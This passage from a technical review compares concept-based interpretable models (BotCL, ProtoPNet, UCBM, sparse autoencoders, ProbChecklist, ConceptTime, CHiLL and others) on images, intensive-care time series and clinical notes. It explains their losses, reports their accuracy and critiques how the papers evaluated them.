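| BotCL with contrastive comparison | 0.740 | 0.795 | 0.980 |

Wang and colleagues used the first 200 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. On birds, BotCL correctly classified about 50 more of some 5,800 test photographs than the ordinary network did, but they don't report how much accuracy varied over repeated runs. The result is good evidence that the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, but weak evidence that it improved it.

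Contrastive comparison uses the same class labels as the main loss, so it adds no information about what a wing or a beak is. It nearly always raised accuracy, and by more on birds than on ImageNet, which has more training images. But it favours any code that members of a class share, whether or not a person would recognise the concepts in it. With only two classes, as in a yes-or-no diagnosis, the contrastive loss is lowest when every concept is on for one class and off for the other, which would make each concept a copy of the class label.

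### Consistent and distinct concepts

Two further losses concern the concepts. For each concept, BotCL sums the descriptions of the 49 positions, weighted by attention, to produce v, a summary of what the concept responded to in that image. BotCL compares these summaries by cosine similarity (sim), which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

Individual consistency means that a concept should respond to similar things in different images. For k concepts, the loss is

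L_con = −(1/k) · Σ_κ Σ_(v, v′) sim(v, v′) / (n_κ(n_κ − 1)),

where n_κ is the number of images in the training batch whose score for concept κ is above the batch average, and the inner sum runs over all pairs of those images. In effect, this is minus the average similarity. If three images have pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the average is 0.6, and training can lower the loss by making the concept stop responding to the odd one out.

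Mutual distinctiveness means that different concepts should respond to different things:

L_dis = Σ_(κ, κ′) sim(v̄_κ, v̄_κ′) / (k(k − 1)).

Here v̄_κ is the combined summary for concept κ over the same above-average images, and the sum runs over all pairs of different concepts.

Both losses measure similarity in the network's own features, which may not match what people see as similar. The distinctiveness loss also compares what two concepts respond to, not whether they are on for the same images. A head concept and a wing concept can have very different features and still always appear together, and a checklist would then count the same evidence twice.

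When Wang and colleagues varied the weights of these two losses, accuracy on birds and ImageNet hardly changed, though it dropped slightly on birds when the weights were zero, and training failed when they were large. The weights affected the quality of the concepts on generated images of simple shapes, where the true concepts are known. Developers therefore can't use accuracy to choose these weights.

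BotCL's accuracy depends on the number of concepts. With 50 concepts, it was about as accurate as an ordinary network on tasks with up to about 200 classes, but less accurate beyond that. Adding concepts may help up to a point. On a task with 50 bird species, accuracy peaked at 150 concepts, and with 300 or more, training failed on every dataset. A model also may not use all its concepts; of 20 concepts for digits, only eight ever switched on.

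BotCL shows its user a heat map for each concept and the training images that score highest for it. The concepts are numbered but not named, so the user has to name them from the images. Switching a concept off gives another clue to its meaning. When Wang and colleagues switched off one concept learned from digits, the reconstruction of a 7 turned into a 9. They also retrieved the photographs whose concept scores were most similar to those of a yellow-headed bird. Switching off the concept that seemed to stand for the head retrieved more black-headed birds, while switching off the one for feet changed nothing, since nearly every photograph shows feet.

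### Prototype parts

A heat map shows where a concept responded, but not what the network compared that spot with. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) makes the comparison part of the model. Its network, ProtoPNet, compares patches of an image with ten prototypes for each class, or 2,000 for 200 bird species. Each prototype ends up identical to the network's representation of a small patch in one training photograph.

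For a new photograph, ProtoPNet computes the squared distance d² between the prototype and each position in the feature map, and converts it to a similarity:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)).

The small constant ε keeps the similarity finite when the match is perfect. If ε is 0.0001, a squared distance of 1 gives a similarity of 0.69, a squared distance of 0.01 gives 4.6, and a perfect match gives 9.2. Each prototype's score comes only from the best-matching position in the image. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the head of a red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.5 against a head prototype for that species, and the wing scored 4.4 against a wing prototype. The total for each species is a weighted sum of such scores.

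Training has three stages:

1. The network learns its features and prototypes together. Besides the classification loss, a cluster cost pulls at least one patch of every image close to a prototype of its own class, and a separation cost pushes all its patches away from the prototypes of other classes.
2. The software replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training image of the same class. Chen and colleagues prove that confident, correct predictions survive this step if the prototypes move only a little.
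3. With everything else fixed, the head learns its final weights, under a penalty that pushes the weights between a prototype and other classes towards zero. This discourages reasoning of the form "it is this species because it does not look like that one".

On cropped bird photographs, ProtoPNet's accuracy ranged from 3.5 percentage points below that of an ordinary network to 2.9 points above it, depending on the image network it was built on. Adding the outputs of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8% but tripled the number of prototypes to inspect.

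The user sees a box around part of the new photograph next to the training patch it resembles. Nobody names the prototypes, but each is assigned to a class. As a result, if two species share a yellow head, the separation cost penalises a yellow-head prototype for either species, whereas a BotCL concept can serve both. A checklist would also need a cut-off for each similarity score, because the scores have no natural threshold for "yes".

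A single patch doesn't show which of its properties the prototype responds to. If the patch shows a striped brown wing, the prototype may respond to the stripes, the brown or the outline. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of these models, describes a variant that shows several example patches per prototype, which makes the common element easier to spot, but without a label to identify it. Some prototypes have no single common element. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which one prototype covers both throats and heads, in different colours, and proposes a way to split such prototypes into their parts.

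Later tests have been less favourable than the original examples. Chen and colleagues reported that the patches nearest to a prototype generally show the same thing, and that software can remove the exceptions, which are mostly background. But according to *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025), ProtoPNet mainly learned low-level image characteristics instead of object parts, and removing prototypes helped only slightly and did not reliably eliminate those showing background. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025) shows examples built on a newer type of image network, in which the strongest responses lie mostly outside the bird. A later variant responded to the bird, but many of its prototypes picked out the same part.

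The heat maps add uncertainty because each position in the feature map depends on a larger area of the photograph than the software highlights. *ProtoMask* (2025) reduces this problem by first dividing the image into segments, so that each prototype can represent only one segment. However, some segments covered much of the object, and many prototypes were duplicates.

### Concepts from a network that is already trained

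BotCL and ProtoPNet learn their concepts and their classifier together. In *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2025) introduce the unsupervised concept bottleneck model (UCBM), which instead extracts concepts from the features of an already trained image network.

Let A be a table with one row of features per image. UCBM looks for two smaller tables, U and C, that minimise

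‖A − UC‖²,

the total squared error when the product UC stands in for A. Each row of C is a concept, and each row of U gives the amounts of the concepts that make up one image. All the entries are zero or positive, so concepts can only add to one another and never cancel out. No class labels enter this step. The concept score for a new image is the cosine similarity between its features and the concept.

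These similarity scores are almost never exactly zero, so every concept has some influence on every prediction. Schrodi and colleagues therefore added a selector that subtracts a learned offset from each score, keeps the highest few and sets the rest to zero. A linear head then makes the prediction from the remaining scores.

| Dataset | Original network | UCBM, all concepts | UCBM, selected concepts | Average number selected |
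|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 80.9% | 79.8% | 79.3% | 42 of 3,000 |
| Birds | 76.7% | 75.2% | 75.0% | 64 of 200 |
| Places, 365 types of scene | 53.7% | 52.4% | 51.2% | 162 of 1,825 |

On ImageNet, dropping nearly 99% of the concepts for each image lowered accuracy by half a percentage point. About five concepts accounted for 95% of a typical prediction.

Keeping a fixed number of concepts per image does not suit a checklist, because if 42 concepts are on in every image, a count over the whole pool is always 42. A concept with the same score can also be marked present in a plain image and absent in a busy one, because selection depends on the other concepts' scores. Schrodi and colleagues tested another selector that avoids both problems by comparing each concept's score with its own cut-off, learned using straight-through gradients. It reached 79.5% on ImageNet with an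 average of 43 concepts. It still passes on the score of each selected concept, so a checklist would need to replace that score with a 1.

UCBM represents each concept by the image crops that score highest on it. To check that the scores respond to what the crops show, Schrodi and colleagues erased parts of photographs. Removing a saw blade lowered the score of the saw-blade concept from about 0.5 to 0.25. They also inspected the top nine crops for 100 randomly chosen concepts and found that 12 of the concepts mixed unrelated things. This inspection relied on the researchers' own judgement and didn't cover crops with middling scores, where a cut-off would usually lie. They also tried using GPT-4o, a language model that accepts images, to name the concepts. Many of the names were poor, especially for abstract concepts, so the researchers corrected them or wrote their own.

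### Sparse autoencoders

Much of the recent work finds concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds the features of a larger one from a long list of values, most of which must be zero. The reasoning in *Position* (2025) is that a dataset may span many concepts, but a single image usually contains only a few. If the autoencoder can use only a few values at a time, each value tends to represent one concept.

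In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, the autoencoder takes an image's features a and computes

h = max(0, W(a − b) + c) and â = Vh + b,

where h is the list of concept values, â is the rebuilt set of features, and W, V, b and c are learned. Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ · (sum of the values in h).

The second term favours short explanations. Ten values of 0.5 make it two and a half times as large as two values of 1 do, so training favours the two values if both sets rebuild the features equally well. Schrodi and colleagues note that a sparse autoencoder performs the same kind of factorisation as their method, UCBM, with different constraints, and UCBM could use one instead.

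The researchers kept 278 concepts for birds, 73 for skin lesions and 2,648 for ImageNet. The language model GPT-4.1 named each one from example images. Because a name is only a guess about what a value in h responds to, they trained a new layer on machine-made labels instead of passing h to the head. They limited the head so that, on average, five concepts made up 95% of the evidence for or against a class. Accuracy was 73.7% on birds, compared with 76.7% for the original network, and 72.2% on ImageNet, compared with 76.2%. On skin lesions, accuracy averaged over the classes was 70.1%, compared with 75.4%. For one lesion, the model wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" and predicted basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. Setting that concept to zero corrected the diagnosis.

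*Concepts from Representations* (2026) applies a sparse autoencoder to CLIP, a network trained on images paired with text. Here too, a language model describes the top-scoring images and proposes the concept names.

Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) developed *AnyBottle* to pick a small set of concepts from an autoencoder with 8,192, since a person can't check thousands. They first train an ordinary classifier, the teacher, and then add concepts one at a time to a simple linear model. In each round, they find the images on which the two models differ most, and the regions that affect the teacher's answer but not the linear model's. Among the concepts active in those regions, they add the one that best explains the remaining difference. On a task with ten everyday classes, the eleventh round added a concept for toothed chains, which helped the linear model recognize chainsaws, and the fifteenth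 added one for small spheres, which helped it recognize golf balls.

| Task | Classes | Concepts selected | Accuracy compared with the teacher, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 10 | 34 | +0.3 |
| Dog breeds | 10 | 37 | −1.8 |
| Machines | 15 | 110 | +0.3 |
| Animals and machines | 20 | 76 | −0.3 |
| Flowers | 102 | 166 | +1.1 |
| Skin lesions | 7 | 447 | −2.2 |

The medical task has the fewest classes but needed by far the most concepts. Stammer and colleagues attribute this to difficult, unbalanced classes and a weak teacher. They also tested binary concepts in the same procedure. These worked, but every dataset needed more of them, and accuracy was usually somewhat lower.

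The user again sees the image regions that activate each concept. An automated agent names each concept after running experiments, such as editing an image to test whether the concept responds to colour or shape. Stammer and colleagues recommend that a person check the results, partly because the method selects concepts that agree with the teacher, whether or not they are medically sound. If the teacher had learned to diagnose skin cancer from a ruler lying next to the lesion, the method could select a ruler concept, and a dermatologist would have to notice it in the list.

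## Concepts learned from time series

A time series is a list of measurements in time order, such as a patient's hourly heart rate over a day. People can usually name what is in a highlighted patch of a photograph, but they have few names for stretches of a heart-rate curve. *ConceptTS* (2026), which uses a language model to guide the choice of concepts for forecasting, notes that a concept may be a trend, a duration or a relationship between several measurements, at different time scales. Some researchers therefore fix the form of each concept before training, so that people can understand it whatever values are learned in training. Others let a network learn any pattern and try to interpret it afterwards.

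### Summaries with learned thresholds

Johnson, Parbhoo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Predictive and Interpretable Timeseries Summaries from ICU Data*, predicted deaths in hospital from data on patients' first 24 hours in intensive care. They selected 11,035 patients, 15.2% of whom died, from MIMIC-III, a database of patients at a Boston hospital. For each of 28 vital signs and laboratory values, their model computes summaries such as the mean, the slope and the share of hours above or below a threshold. It then uses logistic regression to predict death from these summaries.

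The share of hours above a threshold φ is

share = Σ M_t · [X_t > φ] / Σ M_t,

where X_t is the value at hour t, and M_t is 1 if staff took a measurement in that hour and 0 if they did not. The bracket is 1 if the comparison holds and 0 otherwise. The share below a threshold works the same way. Suppose a patient's oxygen saturation was 95, 91, 90 and 94% in four of six hours, and nobody measured it in the other two. With a threshold of 92.36%, two of the four readings are too low, so the share is 0.5. Moving the threshold to 93% leaves the share at 0.5, which means the gradient is zero, as it is for a checklist's count.

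Johnson and colleagues make the threshold trainable by replacing the bracket with a sigmoid:

share = Σ w_t · M_t · sigmoid((X_t − φ) / temperature) / Σ w_t · M_t.

They scale every measurement so that one unit is one standard deviation and set the temperature to 0.1. A reading 0.1 units above the threshold then counts as 0.73 of an hour, one 0.1 units below it as 0.27, and one 0.5 units above it as 0.99. The threshold therefore receives a gradient from readings close to it.

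The weight w_t determines how far back the summary goes. It is another sigmoid, close to 1 for the last C hours and close to 0 before that. The model also learns C.

| Model | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on the values at hour 24 | 0.863 |
| Logistic regression on all hourly values | 0.867 |
| Summaries over all 24 hours | 0.882 |
| Summaries over learned periods | 0.887 |
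| LSTM | 0.900 |

An LSTM is a neural network that reads a series step by step and carries a memory forward. Its standard error was 0.022, so its lead over the summaries could be chance. These are some of the summaries with the largest weights, where a positive weight raises the predicted risk of death:

| Summary | Hours used | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Times staff measured haematocrit (the share of red cells in blood) | 2–24 | −3.81 |
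| Hours with a coma score below 6.08 | 7–24 | 3.37 |
| Hours breathing more than 62.96% oxygen | 16–24 | 2.59 |
| Hours with oxygen saturation below 92.36% | 10–24 | 2.04 |

Several thresholds were close to ones doctors already use. Johnson and colleagues note that patients with coma scores below 6 tend to have severe injuries, and that a saturation consistently below 90% indicates a lack of oxygen. They did not test the summaries with clinicians.

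The same 15 main summaries appeared in repeated runs, but the learned periods sometimes depended on their starting values, possibly because the temperature is low. If the temperature applies to time in hours, a reading one hour inside the period has a weight of 0.99995, so the gradient contains almost no information about where the period should begin.

A share of hours is a number, so developers would need a second cut-off to turn it into a yes-or-no checklist item, for example "oxygen saturation below 92% in at least half of the measured hours".

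### Summaries grouped into concepts

The full model used 401 features, too many for anyone to review together. In *Learning Optimal Summaries of Clinical Time-series with Concept Bottleneck Models*, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2022) put a layer of concepts between the summaries and the prediction. The model learns each concept as a weighted combination of summaries, without concept labels. The task was to predict from six hours of data which of 15,552 intensive-care patients would need vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. About 10% of the patients did.

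After training, a search procedure shortens the concepts. It starts with empty concepts and repeatedly adds one summary to one concept, choosing the addition that most improves the area under the ROC curve. It stops when four concepts contain 40 summaries in total. In the plotted results, the shortened concepts perform about as well as logistic regression on summaries chosen by the same procedure.

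An intensive-care specialist could make sense of the four concepts from one training run. The first combined urine output, blood pressure and urea in the blood, which together indicate kidney function. The second contained common signs of sepsis, and the third described general severity through consciousness, heart rate and breathing. The fourth used only carbon dioxide in the blood. But another model with similar accuracy had only two concepts that resembled these. The other two made little sense to the specialist, who saw no obvious reason to group a measure of blood clotting with the breathing rate. So a concept may not make sense even when each variable in it is easy to understand, and accuracy gives no reason to prefer the model whose concepts do make sense.

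Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez (2024), in *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models*, generate several alternative sets of concepts and let an expert choose among them. On health records with five predefined concepts, their method found four of the five without concept labels. The expert can choose well only if at least one of the proposed sets is sensible.

### One small network per measurement

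In ProbChecklist, Makhija and colleagues gave each vital sign or laboratory value its own small network. A heart-rate concept can therefore be any pattern in the heart rate, but it cannot depend on other measurements. They trained these networks using the probability that at least T concepts are true.

For the mortality task, the researchers took ten hourly series from MIMIC-III, each covering 24 hours. They left out some survivors so that 25% of the remaining patients had died. An LSTM learned two concepts from each series, which gave a checklist of 20 items with an average T of 9.6.

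| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | about 75% | – | 0 |
| Integer-programming checklist on average values | 75.0% | 0.232 | 0.014 |
| LSTMs with logistic regression | 66.6% | 0.403 | 0.684 |
| LSTMs with a small neural network as head | 76.1% | 0.446 | 0.230 |
| ProbChecklist | 77.6% | 0.642 | 0.247 |

Makhija and colleagues also list an accuracy of 80.0% for a network that used all the available series, but the other figures in that row imply about 75%.

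Of the 2,048 test patients, about 512 died. ProbChecklist flagged roughly 200 patients, including 126 of those who died, and missed the other 386. It classified only 53 more patients correctly than a model that always predicts survival.

Accuracy is misleading here because it counts a missed death and a false alarm as equally bad. The LSTMs with logistic regression are less accurate than always answering no, yet they found 68% of the deaths. ProbChecklist can also find more deaths with a different cut-off τ. When Makhija and colleagues chose τ to maximise the F1 score, which balances precision and recall, recall rose to 0.58 (about 297 of the 512 deaths), but accuracy fell to 71.5%, with about 365 false alarms. Whether this is an improvement depends on how a ward responds to alarms.

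The artificial share of deaths also affects the results. ProbChecklist correctly predicted survival for 95.3% of the survivors. With the same error rates in a group where 15% die, as in Johnson and colleagues' data, its accuracy would be 84.7%, slightly below the 85% from always predicting survival. Its precision would fall from 0.64 to about 0.48.

The sepsis results are weaker. Makhija and colleagues used ten series from the PhysioNet 2019 sepsis data, with 56 time steps each, and learned three concepts per series with small convolutional networks, which detect local patterns. The resulting 30-item checklist classified 63.7% of patients correctly, compared with about 63% for always answering no. In a test set of 256 patients, the difference is about two people, and accuracy varied by 1.8 percentage points between runs.

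The earlier integer-programming checklist, which used only summary values, had the same accuracy as ProbChecklist and a higher recall (0.40 versus 0.35). Giving the networks the full series therefore brought no measurable benefit. The task is hard, since even a network that used every series reached only 67.2% accuracy.

High recall can also be misleading. A version with two concepts per series, tuned for the F1 score, detected 98% of the sepsis cases, but only by flagging almost everyone. Its precision was 0.39, barely above the share of the group that had sepsis (about 37%).

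### Reading a concept from a curve

To find out what the mortality concepts meant, Makhija and colleagues plotted patients' curves with heat maps of gradient attribution, which show how strongly a small change in the value at each hour affects a concept score. They had trained these concepts with a regulariser that limits each one to a small part of the series. They found concepts trained without it very hard to explain.

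The heart-rate concept depended mainly on hours 11 to 16. It was false for patients whose heart rate peaked suddenly around that time, and true for those whose heart rate was steady or varied only slightly. One white-cell concept depended on hours 3 to 8. It was true when the count rose and then fell, and false when the count fell first.

The researchers inferred these descriptions by eye from the curves of eight patients, and other descriptions may fit as well. For example, a concept meaning "average heart rate below some value in hours 11 to 16" could also be false for patients with a peak in those hours. Each ticked concept counts towards a prediction of death, so a steady heart rate in those hours makes the model more likely to predict death. A doctor would want to know the reason for this, and why a peak at hour 20 should matter less.

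Another doubt is that part of the white-cell pattern may come from the way software filled the hours without a test. A rise and fall within five hours requires at least three different values, but Makhija and colleagues note that hospitals don't perform most blood tests hourly.

### Missing measurements as a hidden signal

Hospital staff measure some things continuously and others only when they see a reason to. Most networks need a value at every time step, so software has to fill the gaps. Johnson and colleagues, for instance, repeated the patient's most recent measurement, or used the median over all patients if the patient had none yet.

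If a patient has a white-cell test at hour 2 and another at hour 14, the filled series is flat for the 12 hours in between, although nobody knows what the count was. A network can learn that long flat stretches are common among patients whose doctors are not worried. A person looking at the heat map would probably call this concept "stable white-cell count", when it means "no test ordered". The concept might predict the outcome well, but its accuracy could drop if the hospital introduced routine tests, even if the patients stayed the same.

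Which measurements are missing from a patient's record can be a strong signal of the diagnosis. *Modeling Missing Data in Clinical Time Series with RNNs* (Lipton, Kale and Wetzel, 2016) studied diagnoses in a children's intensive-care unit in Los Angeles. Its networks predicted better when they received a yes-or-no marker for each missing value than when software only filled the gaps. Tests of models that received only these markers showed that, for some diseases, the choice of tests was as predictive as the results.

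*Recurrent Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series with Missing Values* (2016) describes a network called GRU-D that receives these markers and the time since each measurement was last available. The elapsed time also helps with irregular timing, because a value from ten minutes ago reflects a patient's present state better than one from ten hours ago. *TA-RNN-Medical-Hybrid* (2026) also gives its network explicit information about time, but still lists irregular records among the main difficulties in predicting deaths in intensive care.

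Extra inputs help the network, but a person reading its concepts still can't tell whether a concept depends on a value or on its absence. Johnson and colleagues' summaries show the difference because they use only actual measurements for the thresholds and count the measurements separately. In their model, frequent haematocrit tests lowered the predicted risk, while frequent checks of the coma score raised it. A checklist could also include an item such as "staff measured lactate in the last six hours", but this would not stop a free-form extractor from also detecting the stretches where missing values were filled in.

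### Shapelets

A shapelet is a short piece of a curve that is typical of one class, so people can look at the pattern. *INSHAPE* (Lee, Lee and Lee, 2026) traces the idea to 2009. Early methods searched all possible pieces of the training series, while later ones treat the shapelet's values as weights and learn them by gradient descent.

To test whether a shapelet s occurs in a series x, software slides it along the series and keeps the best match:

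distance = min over start positions j of Σ_i (x_(j+i) − s_i)².

For the shapelet 0, 3, 0 and the series 1, 0, 2, 0, 1, the distances at the three possible positions are 14, 1 and 14, so the smallest is 1. Applying a cut-off to this smallest distance gives the binary concept "this shape occurs somewhere in the record".

Lee and colleagues argue that shapelets learned for a whole dataset are often too smooth to match any individual curve well. The minimum distance also discards the match's position, so it doesn't show whether a dip came before or after a peak. Their method, INSHAPE, instead divides each series at points where its statistical behaviour changes. One network, the selector, labels each segment yes or no, and a second network makes the prediction from the segments labelled yes, with everything else set to zero. Lee and colleagues report better accuracy than earlier shapelet methods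 on collections of 128 and 30 datasets.

INSHAPE's selector answers yes when a segment is useful for the prediction, which does not mean that a particular pattern is present. The selected segments differ between series, so a checklist could not count them as fixed items. INSHAPE later groups similar segments from many series into shared shapelets, which would be better candidates for checklist items.

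### Where a pattern begins and ends

Choosing the segments first creates a problem of its own. Abeywickrama, Eldele and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series*, observe that finding meaningful patterns requires knowing where segments begin and end, but placing those boundaries requires knowing which patterns to look for. Their system, ConceptTime, uses a forecasting network for both. At each step, the network predicts a mean μ and a variance σ² for the next value x. The surprise is

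½ · (log σ² + (x − μ)² / σ²).

ConceptTime divides a time series into segments, placing boundaries where the actual value is surprising given the forecast, subject to limits on segment length. The surprise depends on both the forecast's error and its standard deviation. If a heart rate is forecast to be 80 but is actually 90, the surprise is 13.2 when the standard deviation is 2, and only 2.8 when it is 10. ConceptTime then describes each segment by how it compared with the forecast and groups these descriptions into 8, 16 or 32 clusters, which serve as the concepts.

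ConceptTime describes each segment of a time series by the mean and variance of a forecast, so a flat stretch after a quiet period and an identical one after a spike can belong to different concepts. On data from wearable sensors, this description gave an accuracy of 87.7%, compared with 42.7% when segments were described by their raw shapes. On an epilepsy dataset, ConceptTime reached almost 98% with only 1% of the task labels. But to understand a concept such as "calmer than expected", a person has to know what the forecasting network predicted. The head, which predicts the label from the concepts, is also a small transformer, a type of neural network that is much harder to follow than a checklist.

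### Concepts inside larger networks

Some forecasting models use concepts that people already understand. *Interpretability for Time Series Transformers using A Concept Bottleneck Framework* (2024) describes training one part of a transformer to resemble a simple forecast from past values and another to represent the hour of the day. The researchers also had to deal with a connection that could let other information bypass these parts. If the bottleneck has only these two parts, the model can learn little that is specific to its subject.

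*CENDRe* (Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe, 2026) looks for concepts in trained convolutional networks. It collects a network's internal values at each time step, sorts them into 50 small clusters, and merges similar clusters into two to ten concepts. It then uses gradients to show which parts of a series each concept responds to.

CENDRe can also compute the gradient for each frequency in a signal. To do this, it applies a Fourier transform, which splits the signal into its frequencies, and then reverses the transform, leaving the signal unchanged. A vibration that looks like noise when plotted over time can then appear as a clear peak. For vibrations from machine bearings, one concept peaked near 2,000 Hz, which an engineer can compare with known fault frequencies.

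Holzapfel and colleagues also tested CENDRe on artificial series containing squares, triangles and circles at known positions. They scored how well the concepts' highlighted regions matched the shapes, and whether the concepts rated as important were the ones that matched. CENDRe scored 0.65 on the first measure and 0.79 on the second, while the group's earlier method, ECLAD-ts, scored 0.74 and 0.56. CENDRe's first score may be lower because the networks used only parts of the shapes, such as the corners of a square.

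A network distinguished normal beats from heart attacks with 91.7% accuracy on recordings of single heartbeats. CENDRe divided the beat into four consecutive stretches. The most important were the main downward deflection and the plateau after it. Cardiologists have names for the parts of a heartbeat, so they could interpret these concepts more easily than a rise and fall in white cells. The researchers have not yet tested whether the concepts help experts, and the method currently works only for convolutional networks.

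Written reports can supply names for concepts learned from electrocardiograms. *CADENCE* (2026) breaks down the internal values of large networks trained on these recordings into concepts called atoms. It labels each atom with the statement most over-represented in the reports for recordings where the atom is active. Five atoms explain much of a diagnosis such as premature ventricular contractions, a type of extra heartbeat. Removing a single atom selectively changed the matching prediction, compared with removing a random atom or one for a different condition. This is good evidence that the predictions depend on the atoms. The names are less certain, because an atom labelled "paced rhythm" could respond to anything common in recordings from patients with pacemakers.

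## Concepts learned from clinical text

Words are easier to read than pixels or hourly measurements, but a single word is rarely enough to identify a concept in a clinical note. For example, "tumour" appears in "large tumour in the left lung", "no sign of a tumour" and "mother died of a brain tumour", but only the first phrase means that the patient has one.

Researchers turn text into yes-or-no concepts in two main ways. They can train a neural network that produces unnamed scores, as for images and time series, and look for the scores' meaning afterwards. Or they can write each concept as a question, such as "Does the patient smoke?", and have a large language model answer it for every note. The question gives the concept an intended meaning, but the model's answers may not match it.

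### Unnamed scores from a language network

Makhija and colleagues tested how well ProbChecklist could identify texts about neoplasms (abnormal growths such as cancers) in a set of 14,438. The texts are abstracts of medical journal articles, about five to seven sentences long, though they call them clinical notes. The results may not carry over to real hospital notes, which may be full of abbreviations and remarks about other conditions, while an abstract normally states its subject in clear prose.

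The extractor is a version of BERT, a network that turns text into an embedding, that other researchers had trained on hospital notes from MIMIC-III. Makhija and colleagues kept its weights fixed and trained only the last step, which turns the embedding into six concept scores. The checklist outputs yes when at least three of the six concepts are true. Each concept can use the whole abstract, whereas concepts in the earlier experiments could use only one image or one vital sign. Nothing therefore restricts a concept to a particular topic, such as symptoms or treatment.

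The test set had 2,888 abstracts, of which 633 were about neoplasms:

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 78.1% | – | 0 |
| BERT with an integer-programming checklist | 73.0% | 0.292 | 0.197 |
| BERT with logistic regression | 80.2% | 0.790 | 0.138 |
| ProbChecklist | 83.2% | 0.616 | 0.623 |

ProbChecklist found about 394 of the 633 positive abstracts and wrongly flagged about 246 others. It classified 148 more abstracts correctly than a model that always answers no, a larger gain than on the sepsis or mortality data. Logistic regression found far fewer positive abstracts, but nearly 80% of its yes answers were correct, so a lower cut-off would probably have raised its recall. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a checklist is the better head for these embeddings.

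Makhija and colleagues also report an accuracy of 81.8% with a small neural network as the head. This can't be right for the same test set, because the reported recall of 0.07 would limit accuracy to 79.6% even with no false positives.

### Naming a score by its words

To find out what the six concepts meant, Makhija and colleagues trained a decision tree to imitate each one. Each tree uses the words that occur in an abstract to predict whether the concept is true. They listed the words in the first five layers of each tree, which can hold up to 31 words, and kept only those that were unique to one concept. The final checklist describes each concept by words that should be present and words that should be absent.

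Deleting the shared words makes the lists look distinct even if the concepts overlap. Suppose the tree for one concept uses "carcinoma", "tumour", "biopsy" and "lung", and the tree for another uses "carcinoma", "tumour", "chemotherapy" and "breast". After the deletion, the first concept seems to be about lung biopsies and the second about breast cancer treatment, yet both may depend almost entirely on the deleted words. Decision trees tend to put the most informative words at the top, so the deleted words may be the ones that matter most. All six concepts could even be near copies of one answer, which would work just as well with a T of 3. Counting how often each pair of concepts agrees on the same abstracts would reveal this overlap.

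The trees are also based only on whether a word occurs. BERT's embedding depends on context, so a concept could distinguish "metastases" from "no metastases", which a tree cannot do. How well the lists describe the concepts depends on how often the trees and the concepts agree, which Makhija and colleagues do not report.

*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) describes a newer method that keeps the context. It uses a sparse autoencoder to split the internal values of a clinical language model into concepts. For each concept, software collects the passages around the words that activate it most. A second language model then describes what the passages have in common and judges whether the concept is relevant to the task or an artefact, such as boilerplate text. It also suggests medical keywords, which the software looks up in a database of standard diagnosis codes. The second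 model can choose only from the codes the search returns, so it can't invent one. As with image crops, the description is based only on the strongest examples.

### Questions as concepts

With questions, the name comes first. The following invented note is from a patient's fifth day in hospital:

> Day 5. Breathing easier, on room air since yesterday. Denies chest pain. Lives alone, daughter visits. Plan: continue oxygen at 2 litres, heart tablets as before.

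The doctor copied the plan from an earlier note and forgot to remove the oxygen. Suppose a checklist predicts readmission if at least two of three questions get a yes:

| Question | Careful reader | Model that relies on the plan | Search for matching words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the patient have chest pain? | no | no | yes |
| Does the patient need oxygen? | no | yes | yes |
| Does the patient lack support at home? | yes | yes | yes |
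| Number of yes answers | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Prediction | no readmission | readmission | readmission |

The word search gets the first question wrong because it ignores "denies". The language model interprets the negation correctly but treats the copied plan as current, so it wrongly answers yes to the second question. A nurse who checks that answer can find the conflicting sentences and change it to no, which changes the prediction.

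The third question is vague. Another careful reader might answer no because the daughter visits, and the model would then predict no readmission even with the wrong answer about oxygen. "Does the note say that the patient lives alone?" has a clearer answer, and "Is the patient receiving oxygen today?" makes mistaking an old plan for a current one less likely.

McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues (2023), in *CHiLL*, tested this approach on hospital records. They used Flan-T5, a language model small enough to run on one graphics processor, so a hospital wouldn't have to send its notes to an outside company. The software inserts the text and a question into a prompt and reads the probabilities of the next word. The binary concept is true if "yes" is the most probable word. The concept score is

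p = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)).

If "yes" has a probability of 0.3 and "no" of 0.1, the score is 0.75. The head is a logistic regression on the answers.

Flan-T5 processed the notes in up to four chunks, and each concept took the highest score from any chunk. This helps when only one sentence mentions a condition, but one wrong yes can decide the answer. If each chunk independently had a 5% chance of producing a false yes, there would be an 18.5% chance of at least one across four chunks. *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), which adds answers from clinical notes to a model that diagnoses a severe form of lung failure, uses the same rule, so a single yes makes the concept true.

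For readmission and death in hospital, McInerney and colleagues asked about the ten most common diagnosis codes. They added two questions of their own, on whether the patient had a chronic illness and whether the condition was life-threatening. For chest x-rays, they used only the written reports, which other researchers also use to guide concepts learned from the images. A radiologist on the team wrote 105 questions, such as "Does this patient have an enlarged heart?" The table gives the area under the ROC curve:

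| Input to the prediction | Readmission | Death in hospital | X-ray findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answers | 0.603 | 0.719 | 0.828 |
| Concept scores | 0.626 | 0.806 | 0.889 |
| Recorded diagnosis codes | 0.645 | 0.697 | – |
| Weighted counts of 30,000 words | 0.694 | 0.872 | 0.952 |
| BERT, trained on the task | 0.661 | 0.874 | 0.991 |
| Flan-T5 asked for the outcome directly | 0.579 | 0.816 | 0.800 |

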